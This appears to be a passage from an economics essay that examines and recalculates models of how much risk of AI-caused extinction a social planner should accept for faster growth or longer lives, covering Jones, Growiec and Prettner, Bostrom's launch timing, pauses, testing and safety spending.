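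Small gains in longevity can therefore outweigh enormous gains in wealth. With growth still at 2%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 116 is worth as much to the planner as infinite consumption if γ = 2, and five extra years are enough if γ = 3.

These results assume that years of life, unlike dollars, have no diminishing returns apart from the discount rate. One could reasonably value a second century of life less than the first. If each year of it were worth half as much, and the planner did not discount, doubling a 100-year life would justify a risk of 33% instead of 50%. That would still be far above any risk that gains in consumption could justify at γ = 2.

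The timing of the fall in the death rate makes a larger difference. Jones assumes it happens on the first day, but new treatments take years to develop and spread. If growth rose at once but the death rate halved only after 20 years, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 23%, and with a delay of 50 years it would be 15%.

The size of the medical gain is also easy to misread, because halving mortality would lengthen real lives much less than it does in Jones's model. SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that cutting mortality in half raises the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". In his model, halving mortality doubles life expectancy because people face the same death rate at every age. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult life. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, a typical person would reach each level of risk about eight years later and live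 about eight years longer. Doubling the human lifespan would require slowing ageing itself. Without discounting, a rise in life expectancy from 80 years to 88 justifies a risk of 1 − 80/88, or 9%, which is considerable but far below the 50% that the same calculation gives for a doubling.

### Longer lives or more people

Jones's planner counts years of life regardless of who lives them. Apart from discounting, one person living 200 years counts the same as two people living 100 years each. The mortality result therefore depends on how many people are alive, which depends on what happens to births.

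Jones holds the birth rate, b, constant. He specifies only that ρ − b is 1%, but suppose that b is 1% and ρ is 2%, so that births and deaths would balance without the technology. When the technology halves the death rate, the population grows by 0.5% a year indefinitely. It is 2.7 times its original size after 200 years and 12 times after 500. The planner counts the utility of all these additional people as a benefit of the technology.

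Now suppose the birth rate falls by half a percentage point along with the death rate. The population follows its old path, but people live twice as long and half as many are born. R = ρ − b + m stays at 2% because the changes in b and m cancel. The only change in the planner's calculation is the rise in growth to 10%, so the cutoff returns to 4.9% and she gains nothing from the doubling of everyone's lifespan.

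Births could also move the other way. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, objects that a technology able to double lifespans would surely affect birth rates as well, and replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth. In the singularity case, the acceptable risk then rises in a straight line with that rate until the planner will accept near-certain extinction. On Jones's baseline numbers with γ = 2 and 10% growth, the possibilities look like this:

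| What happens to births when the death rate halves | Extinction cutoff |
|---|---|
| Birth rate falls by half a percentage point, so population follows its old path | 4.9% |
| Number of births each year stays constant | 21% |
| Birth rate stays constant, as Jones assumes | 29% |
| Birth rate rises by half a percentage point | 53% |

Only the 4.9% and the 29% correspond to entries in Jones's own table. The 21% comes from assuming a constant number of births in his model, again with ρ at 2% and a population that would otherwise have been stable. After the death rate halves, the population rises more and more slowly towards twice its original size, and is about 60% larger after 200 years.

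Jones anticipates part of this objection and answers it with a simpler example. Imagine a world in which N people are born each year, everyone lives for exactly LE years, utility is constant, and nobody discounts the future. Expected welfare is

W = (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c).

If life expectancy doubles, welfare doubles, so the planner will accept a risk of up to 50%. The population in this example settles at a new level instead of growing forever, which is good evidence that the mortality result doesn't depend on endless population growth. The table supports this, since the acceptable risk falls only from 29% to 21% when population growth eventually stops.

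This is a weaker answer to the wider question of whether the gain comes from longer lives or from more people, because the population in Jones's example still doubles. If births halved while lifespans doubled, N · LE would stay the same, and the planner would accept no risk for the longer lives. The 50% figure also comes from comparing two settled populations, which ignores the long transition between them. Discounting reduces the value of a larger population in the distant future, which is why the same assumption about births produces 21% in the full model.

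Houlden's post describes what appears to be a later version of the model, in which the planner adds up each generation's lifetime utility, counted from birth. The planner discounts later generations at a different rate from the one people apply to their own futures. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the value of a life by a third, and a singularity that also doubles life expectancy is worth a risk of about 25% when γ is high.

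This version probably explains why the numbers in Jones's slides differ from those in the working paper. If both discount rates are 1% and the number of births is constant, the cutoff for 10% growth is 2.2% with γ = 2 and 0.5% with γ = 3, close to the "2% or less" in the slides. Halving the death rate raises these to 27% and 25%. The cutoffs for growth are lower than in the working paper because this version gives more weight to later generations, who would have been rich in any case.

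The result still depends on births when the planner counts by generations. If births halved at once in this version, the planner would reject the technology even if it were perfectly safe, because there would be half as many lives and each would be worth only about a third more.

### What people now alive would want

A planner who treats a newborn as a full replacement for someone who dies sees no benefit in doubling everyone's lifespan if the population stays the same. She is a strange guide to what people want, because people probably don't see their own deaths this way. They pay to reduce their own risk of death even though others will be born whether they survive or not.

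For someone who cares only about her own future and discounts it by 1% a year, expected lifetime utility follows the same formula as the planner's welfare, with R equal to 1% plus her death rate. Every cutoff in Jones's table therefore applies to her too, including the 29% for faster growth and a halved death rate at γ = 2. Her cutoff stays at 29% even if births fall, because births do not affect her utility. The objection about population therefore undermines the 29% as a judgement about total welfare, but not as a description of the risk a self-interested person would accept.

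Her calculation leaves out everyone who is not yet born. She considers human extinction no worse than her own death, so she would take the same gamble if it risked only her own life. If she also gave some weight to total welfare, and the population followed its old path, her cutoff would lie between 4.9% and 29%, depending on how much she cared about people who do not exist yet, which γ and v do not determine.

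The risk she would accept also depends on how many years she has left. The model's constant death rate gives everyone another 100 years on average, whatever their age, but the estimate of v is based on a 40-year-old with 40 years left. If she knows she will live exactly 40 more years, γ is 2, and she discounts her own future by 1% a year, she would accept a 6% risk of extinction for growth of 10% instead of 2%. If better medicine also gave her eight more years, about what halving death rates at every age would achieve, she would accept a 20% risk.

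## Growiec and Prettner, and why the same risk aversion can give far smaller cutoffs

With γ = 2, the planner in Jones's second model accepts a risk of up to 4.9% in return for growth of 10% a year. When Growiec and Prettner use γ = 2, their planner accepts a risk of only 0.00115%, or about one in 87,000, even though the technology raises growth to 30% a year. Faster growth should justify more risk. The difference, a factor of more than 4,000, comes almost entirely from the level of consumption at which Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero.

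### From an AI takeover to two growth rates

Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, and his co-author Klaus Prettner published the paper in the journal *Economic Modelling* in 2026. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. Such AI arrives with probability p₁. It then takes over with probability p₂, after which people can no longer intervene in the most important decisions. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI cannot correct its goals when circumstances change, and this too ends in extinction or permanent loss of human control. The overall probability of disaster is

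p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is 19%.

Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can explode only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Their planner therefore compares growth of 1.75% a year without danger from AI to growth of 5% to 40% a year after a takeover. The cutoff thus applies to the risk of extinction given a takeover, which can be much higher than p(doom). For example, when all four probabilities are one half, a takeover ends in disaster three times out of four.

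### Cutoffs from 45% to about one in 87,000

With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the highest acceptable risk of extinction at the moment of takeover is 45% for log utility, 0.28% for γ = 1.5 and 0.00115% for γ = 2. With γ = 0.7, welfare under 30% growth is infinite, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

Faster growth changes the cutoff greatly only when γ is low. Raising the technology's growth rate from 5% to 40% moves the cutoff from 9% to 53% with log utility, but only from 0.0005% to 0.0012% with γ = 2. A lower discount rate raises the cutoff with log utility and lowers it with γ = 2.

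The choice of γ also changed the paper's main result between versions. Growiec (2026) used a baseline of γ = 2 in the February slides, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and found a cutoff of one in a hundred thousand. The revised paper uses a baseline of γ = 1.5 and finds a cutoff of 0.28%, about 240 times as high. In Jones's first model, the same change in γ only doubles the accepted risk, from 4% to 8%.

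### A subsistence minimum of one dollar

Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ),

which becomes log C when γ = 1. C is consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, so utility is zero at C = 1. This is Jones's function with ū fixed at 1/(γ − 1) instead of fitted to what people pay for safety, so the value of life depends on γ and on how far today's consumption is above the minimum.

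That distance can be worked out from the cutoff for log utility. If consumption starts at C₀ and grows at a rate g, utility after t years is log C₀ + gt, and its discounted total is (log C₀)/ρ + g/ρ². Comparing the totals with and without the technology gives

p* = (g_AI − g₀)/(ρ log C₀ + g_AI),

where g_AI is growth after a takeover and g₀ is growth without one. The unrounded cutoff is 45.3642%. The difference in growth rates is 0.2825, and dividing it by 0.453642 gives 0.6227. Subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.03 leaves log C₀ = 10.76, so C₀ is about 47,000. Using that number in the formulas for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 reproduces the other two cutoffs, 0.28% and 0.00115%, which the calculation did not use.

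So the planner behaves as if people today consume 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. An average American consumes close to $47,000 a year, and if the number comes from that figure, the subsistence minimum is one dollar a year.

With γ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, which is 0.99998 today and can never exceed 1, so people are already almost as well off as anyone could ever be. Even infinite consumption would add only about 0.002% to their utility, so no technology that merely raises consumption could justify a larger risk of extinction than that. With γ = 1.5, further consumption can add at most about half a per cent.

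The value of a year of life, v, shows how far this is from people's behaviour. For this utility function,

v = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), or log C when γ = 1.

At C = 47,000, v is about 11 for log utility, 430 for γ = 1.5 and 47,000 for γ = 2, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration. If an average person consumes $47,000 a year, a year of life is worth about $500,000 with log utility, $20 million with γ = 1.5 and $2.2 billion with γ = 2. With γ = 2, a person would pay about $2,100 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing a year of life, compared with 28 cents if v = 6.

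The cutoff also depends heavily on the unit of measurement. If consumption were in thousands of dollars and utility were still zero at 1, the cutoff for γ = 2 would rise to 1.2%. If consumption were in cents, the cutoff would fall to about one in nine million. Growiec and Prettner say that dividing by a subsistence minimum makes the function independent of units. That is true if the minimum is a real quantity, such as the cost of enough food and shelter to survive, but not if it is one unit of whatever currency the data use.

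### The same calculation with one value of life

To separate the effect of curvature from the effect of the value of life, let G(g) be the benefit of growth at rate g over constant consumption, averaged over the discounted future. If G is measured in years of today's consumption, CRRA utility gives

G(g) = g/(ρ + (γ − 1)g),

and the cutoff is

p* = (G(g_AI) − G(g₀))/(v + G(g_AI)).

The numerator is what the technology adds, and the denominator is what people lose if it kills them. The zero point affects the cutoff only through v.

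The table uses the 3% discount rate and growth of 30% instead of 1.75%. The published cutoffs in the third row come from the paper, and the other entries are calculated from these formulas.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the technology adds, in years of today's consumption | 9.4 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| Implied v in the paper | 11 | 430 | 47,000 |
| Cutoff in the paper | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
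| Cutoff with the paper's log-utility v (10.76) in every column | 45% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| Cutoff with v = 6 in every column | 59% | 16% | 8% |

In the paper, the cutoff for γ = 2 is about 39,000 times smaller than the cutoff for log utility. If v is held at 6, it is only seven and a half times smaller. Most of the fall in the published cutoffs therefore occurs because the value of life rises with γ. This doesn't depend on Jones's estimate of v, because holding v at the paper's own log-utility value gives a similar pattern.

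Curvature still reduces the value of what the technology adds, from 9.4 years of consumption to about half a year. That gain can justify a risk of several per cent if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, but almost no risk if a year of life is worth 47,000.

The same formula gives Jones's 4.9% cutoff for γ = 2 if g_AI is 10%, g₀ is 2%, v is 6, and his net discount rate of 2% replaces ρ. Replacing his growth and discount rates with those of Growiec and Prettner raises the cutoff to 7.8%, but their high value of life lowers it by more than these rates raise it.

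One of those assumptions is that growth stays at 1.75% unless AI takes over. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, powerful AI under human control would also speed up growth, though by less than an AI takeover would. If it could safely raise growth to 5% a year, the cutoffs with v = 6 would fall to 52%, 10% and 4%.

### Extinction that comes later

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that appear after the takeover. In one case, extinction is certain but happens only after a delay, and they ask how long the delay must be for the technology to be worthwhile. In another, the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption towards an upper limit. The table compares their results with the same calculations for v = 6, again with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. For simplicity, the last row treats the yearly risk as constant, which makes little difference because in the paper it starts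 at about 90% of its limit.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest acceptable delay before certain extinction, in the paper | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| The same with v = 6 | 34 years | 63 years | 85 years |
| Highest acceptable limit on the yearly risk, in the paper | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |
| The same with v = 6 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.25% |

A planner can accept certain extinction after 85 years only because she discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare 85 years from now counts for about 8% as much as welfare today.

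In another case, the yearly risk rises without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. With log utility, the planner would accept a risk that starts at 0.9% a year and reaches 2.2% after 50 years, which would give humanity about 52 more years on average. With γ = 1.5 or 2, she would accept some risk, but too little for Growiec and Prettner's numerical method to distinguish from zero, so they conclude that she would never use the technology. With γ = 2 and v = 6, she would accept a yearly risk that starts at about 0.14% and reaches 0.33% after 50 years.

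One result in the Growiec slides cannot be right. With γ = 2, a planner supposedly accepts a 30% risk of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives, another 30% risk at least 1,785 years later. But she would reject any immediate risk above 0.00115%, so she would refuse the first 30% risk even if the later danger never came. The revised paper has a different example, with γ = 1.5, an immediate risk of 0.003% and a possible second disaster after 50 years. The planner accepts a probability of up to 1.2% for the second disaster, or up to 68% with v = 6.

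### The case for a subsistence threshold

Growiec and Prettner have a good reason to include a subsistence threshold. If people cannot survive below it, nobody alive has negative utility, so their model avoids Chen's problem of counting death as an improvement. It also does not rely on the disputed value of a statistical life.

These arguments support having a threshold, but not one as low as a dollar a year. They also do not show that life at the threshold is worth no more than death. People close to starvation usually struggle to stay alive, which suggests that their utility is still well above zero. The consumption needed to survive is different from the consumption that makes life worth living, but the utility function treats them as the same.

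Growiec and Prettner suggest that future work use Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to the timing of consumption. That would address a weakness of CRRA utility, but we would still need separate evidence for v.

Growiec and Prettner cite the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson to explain why individual attitudes to risk may not carry over to humanity as a whole. Robson and Samuelson argue that evolution should make people more averse to a risk that strikes everyone together than to an equal risk that strikes people independently. Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner note that the leaders of AI companies, who may make the decision, are probably less cautious than most people. They treat γ of 1 or below as a way to partly account for this. But the risk tolerance of AI executives is better evidence of what will happen than of what would be good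 for everyone else.

Someone might still defend a cutoff near one in 87,000 by arguing that extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive and the loss of their future consumption. With γ = 2 and v = 6, they would have to treat extinction as about 6,800 times as bad as the model does. A person could hold that view, but they should state it as an explicit assumption. In the paper, the extra weight on survival comes from the zero point, and it changes with γ for no ethical reason.

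### Which zero point could be defended

A realistic subsistence minimum would be hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. The next table keeps the paper's utility function, growth rates and discount rate, assumes that people consume $47,000 today, and changes only the zero point. The first row matches the published cutoffs, and the other rows are new calculations.

| Consumption at which utility is zero | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
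|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a year | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
| $100 a year | 58% | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| $1,000 a year | 68% | 9% | 1.2% |
| $5,000 a year | 77% | 21% | 6% |

With γ = 2, the cutoff is nearly proportional to the zero point, so a thousandfold error in the zero point produces a roughly thousandfold error in the cutoff. With log utility, the same error changes the cutoff by less than a factor of two.

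A zero point of $1,000 a year, a little under $3 a day, is easier to defend as a subsistence minimum than any other figure in the table. But with γ = 2 it implies a v of 46, which makes a year of life worth about $2.2 million, nearly nine times the $250,000 that Jones derives from what Americans pay for safety. Setting v to 6 moves the zero point to about $6,700, which is implausibly high for the world's poor. If utility at subsistence is well above zero, v is even higher than 46 and the conflict is worse.

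If γ is the same at every level of consumption, it must be about 1.2 to fit both a zero point of $1,000 and v = 6, and the cutoff would then be 29%. This is consistent, but it makes how much people would gain from consumption far above today's level depend on assumptions about life at a few dollars a day.

That connection is unnecessary. Suppose γ is about 1.2 below today's average consumption and 2 above it. The zero point is then $1,000, v is 6, and the cutoff is 7.8%, the same as when γ is 2 everywhere. Consumption never falls below today's level in this comparison, so the utility function's shape below that level affects the cutoff only through v. The implausible zero point of $6,700 is therefore a reason to doubt that the function describes poor people's lives well, but not to reject the 7.8% for people who already consume the average.

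Estimating v directly makes more sense than choosing a zero point and accepting whatever v it implies. The economist Philip Trammell estimates v directly in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, and also allows the same consumption to give different utility in different years.

That flexibility may matter a great deal. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the value of a statistical life to estimate that lifetime utility in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940. A fixed log or CRRA function implies that it has about doubled. If the larger estimate is right, no single level of consumption can serve as the zero point across decades. But the estimate is sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the same method implies that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. Measuring v from present-day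 choices avoids this uncertainty about the past, but estimating how much survivors would gain still requires assuming that today's utility function will describe their lives.

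## The option of waiting for a lower risk

An extinction cutoff compares using a technology now with never using it. A society could usually also wait and use it later. If the technology would be safer by then, a risk below the cutoff may still be too high to accept today.

### When a one-year delay pays

Let W be the discounted value of the future if the technology succeeds, p the risk of extinction today and p′ the risk a year from now. Using the technology today is worth (1 − p)·W. Waiting gives everyone one more ordinary year, worth Y, and then the same prize a year later at the new risk. With a yearly discount factor d, waiting is better if

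Y + d·(1 − p′)·W > (1 − p)·W.

This example assumes v = 6, a total discount rate of 2%, growth of 10% a year after adoption, a risk of 5% today, and constant consumption until adoption. W is then 550 with log utility and 341.7 with γ = 2, measured in years of today's consumption. The ordinary year is worth 5.94, less than 6 because of discounting within the year, and d is 0.98.

If the risk stayed at 5%, a year's delay would mean a loss worth 4.4 years of consumption with log utility, but only half a year with γ = 2. Each percentage point cut from the risk is worth 5.4 years of consumption with log utility and 3.3 years with γ = 2. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points with log utility, or about 0.15 points with γ = 2.

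A shortcut gives almost the same answers. The risk has to fall each year by more than

R·(p\* − p),

where R is the total discount rate and p\* is the cutoff for using the technology now instead of never. Here p\* is 45% for log utility and 12% for γ = 2. (The 12% is higher than the 4.9% in Jones's second model because consumption here doesn't grow without the technology.) When the risk is just below the cutoff, the technology is barely worth having, so postponing it costs almost nothing and a tiny improvement in safety justifies the wait.

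The same reasoning shows when to stop waiting. If the risk falls by a constant proportion each year, at a continuous rate s, the planner should use the technology once the risk reaches

p\* · R/(R + s).

The table applies this to a risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, if the alternative is never | 45% | 12% | 7% |
| Fall in a 5% risk that justifies a year's delay, in percentage points | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
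| Risk at which to stop waiting | 7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Best delay if the risk is 5% today | none | 9 years | 14 years |

At this rate of progress, the option to wait divides every cutoff by about six. A planner with γ = 2 who would accept a 12% risk if she had to choose now or never should wait until the risk is below 2%. A planner with log utility should accept the 5% risk at once, because waiting would reduce it by only a tenth, or 0.5 percentage points, and she would need a reduction of 0.8 points to justify the delay.

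These thresholds depend on the other assumptions too. A total discount rate of 1% would lower the required fall to 0.58 points for log utility and 0.08 for γ = 2. If consumption grew by 2% a year during the wait, the required fall would be 0.64 points for log utility, and the planner with γ = 2 would wait whatever the size of the fall, since 5% is above her 4.9% cutoff. If the technology also halved the death rate, as in Jones's more optimistic case, the required fall would instead rise to 1.2 points for log utility and 0.6 for γ = 2.

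### Pauses in Jones's model

Houlden's version of Jones's first model has 2% growth when the technology is not in use, and he also adds a pause before its use begins. In his main example, the technology raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He assumes that a six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. He reports that the pause raises welfare, by up to 3.27%, only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the other cases he reports losses, typically of 0.4%.

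The losses from a pause at higher γ are doubtful. With γ = 2, v = 6 and a 2% discount rate, a planner in this set-up would use the technology for about 2.4 years. Cutting the yearly risk by a tenth lowers the total chance of extinction from 2.4% to 2.2%, which is worth about 0.8 years of today's consumption. Delaying the growth by six months loses only about a sixth of a year of consumption, so the pause raises welfare by about 0.2%.

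Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original results include pauses of 5 and 13 years, the longer of which cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%, but none at higher γ. In August 2025 he added a note saying that the code had stopped at a local optimum and that corrected code finds pauses missing from the original table. A recalculation for γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate agrees with the correction. If the yearly risk falls by 10% a year, the best pause is about 15 years, after which the planner uses the technology for about six years at a total risk of 1.4%. Pauses of 10 or 20 years are nearly as good. Contrary to the original table, a higher γ therefore strengthens the case for a pause, because delaying extra consumption matters less to a planner who gains little from it.

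### People who may die before the technology arrives

Those calculations mostly leave out the people alive today who will die waiting for a technology that might have saved them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, focuses on these deaths in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares the choice to deciding when to have risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient who waits for a more skilful surgeon could die of the disease first.

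People in his model have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old from then on, so they live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice were now or never, a launch would lengthen the average life at any extinction risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. Without discounting, and with risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk reaches about 19%. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20% and a little over nine years from 50%. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

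In these results, 1,400 years of life count as 35 times as good as 40. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so Bostrom also applies a CRRA function to discounted, quality-adjusted life-years. His γ measures how fast extra years lose value, whereas Jones's γ concerns consumption. Bostrom takes a central value of 0.26 from research in health economics, with 0.15 and 0.35 as alternatives. The table shows his preferred delays with a 3% discount rate and a life after success twice as good as life now.

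| Risk today, and how fast it falls | γ = 0 | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, halving each year | none | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 20%, falling 10% a year | none | 2 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | none | 1 year | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 6.7 years | 7.7 years | 8.4 years | 9.0 years |
| 80%, falling 10% a year | 11.1 years | 11.9 years | 12.5 years | 13.0 years |

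Risk aversion lengthens the delay mainly by giving more weight to the years people would live before a possible catastrophe. A successful launch today is worth about 65 discounted, quality-adjusted years. One more ordinary year is worth 1/65 of that launch with γ = 0, while the first such year is worth 1/22 of it with γ = 0.26. Risk aversion moderately lowers the risk that people finally accept. If the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, they launch at 21% instead of 25%.

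Part of that effect arises because Bostrom treats deaths inconsistently, averaging over natural deaths before he applies the utility function but not over deaths from AI. With γ = 0.26, a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe therefore lowers expected utility by about 1%, while a 1% chance of dying naturally during the wait lowers it by only about 0.74%. A planner might have reasons to consider extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths, but a person who cares only about her own survival would not.

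The results also don't show what a much more cautious person would choose, because Jones's γ of 2 can't simply be put into Bostrom's utility function. That function has no constant term, and once γ reaches 1 it makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no probability of success could justify an immediate launch.

The size of the gain from success explains most of the difference from the earlier calculation. If the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's planner, who expects success to bring centuries of better life, launches at once for every value of γ that Bostrom considers. The planner with γ = 2 in consumption waits nine years because success would only make them richer.

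#### How many people die during a short delay

Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population. The rates differ because most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die in the next few. A constant rate spreads their deaths evenly over time, so it makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be.

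This matters a great deal for the shorter waits. Without discounting, replacing 2.5% with the present death rate lowers the risk at which to launch from about 19% to 6%. Someone who starts at 20%, with the risk falling 10% a year, would then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, which would shorten the wait slightly. As Bostrom notes, old and seriously ill people would still want an early launch, because their death rates are far above average.

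Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. In one example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a system is ready now with a 50% risk, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The best pause is 1.3 years. If ordinary mortality dropped at once to the level the paper assumes superintelligence would bring, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper objects that it treats better medicine as a sensitivity check and gives it no probability. The objection is a good one, because the case for hurrying depends on there being no other way to save the people who would die during the pause.

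Another commenter argues that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replies that he wants to work out what follows from counting only existing people, and that he does not endorse this as a complete ethical view. His delays are therefore best read as those people would prefer if they placed no value on humanity continuing after them.

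### Learning before an irreversible step

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody makes the technology safer. Suppose a 5% risk means a one-in-twenty chance that the technology is certain to kill everyone, and a year of testing might reveal whether it is. If the test reveals the danger, society abandons the technology and continues at today's consumption. Under the earlier assumptions and with no false alarms, the year of testing is worthwhile under log utility if it would detect a deadly technology at least 30% of the time. With γ = 2, a 3% detection rate is enough.

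This information is unusually valuable when the risk is extinction, because nobody can reverse the decision after learning that it was wrong. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy with many sectors, where a new technology speeds up growth but people may misuse it, and society learns about the dangers over time. They conclude that the best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning it starts slowly and then speeds up.

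Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology with faster growth may call for slower adoption if the damage from misuse is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more productive technology then does more harm if it turns out to be dangerous. In Jones's kind of gamble, the loss from extinction is the same however productive the technology was. In the one-year calculation, raising growth from 10% to 30% means that a year's delay gives up more, so the fall in risk needed to justify waiting increases from 0.8 to 1.3 points under log utility. With γ = 2, it increases only from 0.15 to 0.17. Acemoglu and Lensman's result is therefore evidence for caution about damage that grows with the technology's productivity, but it does not directly apply to a fixed chance of extinction.

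In the researchers' model, companies may adopt new technology too quickly because they do not bear all the damage they cause. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally does not produce the best outcome. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the researchers suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

Gradual adoption is most useful when limited use reveals the danger without causing the catastrophe. If a technology is harmless in small trials and lethal only at full scale, society may learn little about the catastrophic risk from a slow rollout. But for AI, Bostrom assumes that safety research will advance fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and pausing before full deployment.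 In one scenario, the system is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. After the system arrives, progress is very fast for a few months and slows over the following years. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause after the system arrives is 1.3 years.

He also adds tests to this model. The planner does not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. If the system is ready now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15% to 17%. Expected utility rises in both scenarios, because the planner can launch early when the tests suggest the system is safe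 and wait longer when they suggest it is dangerous. Testing loses this benefit if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

harsimony asks what would happen to a society that applied an extinction cutoff at several turning points. Ten separate gambles with a 4.9% risk each would give a total chance of extinction of about 40%. A society that expects to face more such choices has less to lose in each one, since it may not survive the others, but it also has more reason to look for ways of making all of them safer.

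### When waiting does not help

All of these delays make sense only if risk falls while society waits. If the risk stays the same, the planner should use the technology immediately when the risk is below the cutoff and never when it is above. Houlden points out that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could raise the risk. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Computing power and algorithms might keep improving during a ban on building new systems, making progress sudden and harder to control once the ban ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, which would forfeit the benefits. He considers a pause by a leading developer less prone to these problems than a government moratorium, but the developer's pause can last only until a competitor catches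 up.

Because the planner maximises expected utility, the one-year calculation depends on the average change in risk. Suppose a pause has an even chance of lowering a 5% risk by two percentage points or raising it by one. On average it lowers the risk by half a point, which is enough to justify a year's delay with γ = 2 but not with log utility. If the chance of lowering the risk were one in three, the average change would be zero and the pause would not be worthwhile for either planner.

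Humanity also faces other dangers while it waits. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-time risk of launching advanced AI against the risk that something else destroys civilisation first. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of that background risk. If other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that the technology would remove, the fall in the technology's own risk needed to justify a year's delay rises from 0.15 to 0.24 percentage points with γ = 2, and from 0.82 to 0.91 with log utility. If the technology would not remove those dangers, they would also threaten its benefits, and there would be much less reason to hurry.

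## Spending to reduce the risk

Waiting makes a technology safer only if someone works on its safety, and that work costs money. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI regardless and asks how much income a society should give up to make extinction less likely.

Jones starts from the premise that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, a little more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is 10 or 20 years away, people could spread the cost, and he estimates they would pay 5% to 10% of their income each year. That is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

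Jones also makes a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He treats this only as a suggestive benchmark, since there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount. The loss was also short-lived, and 4% in one year is equivalent to 0.4% a year for a decade.

### How spending lowers the risk in Jones's model

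The model follows a representative person who cares only about her own life. She gives up a share s of her income each year for T years, after which humanity either dies out, with probability δ(s), or survives. She maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(s))·βV,

where c is what she has left to consume, V is the utility of the rest of her life and β discounts it. She should keep raising s until the utility she loses from giving up a little more consumption equals the expected utility it saves:

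u′(c) = −δ′(s)·βV.

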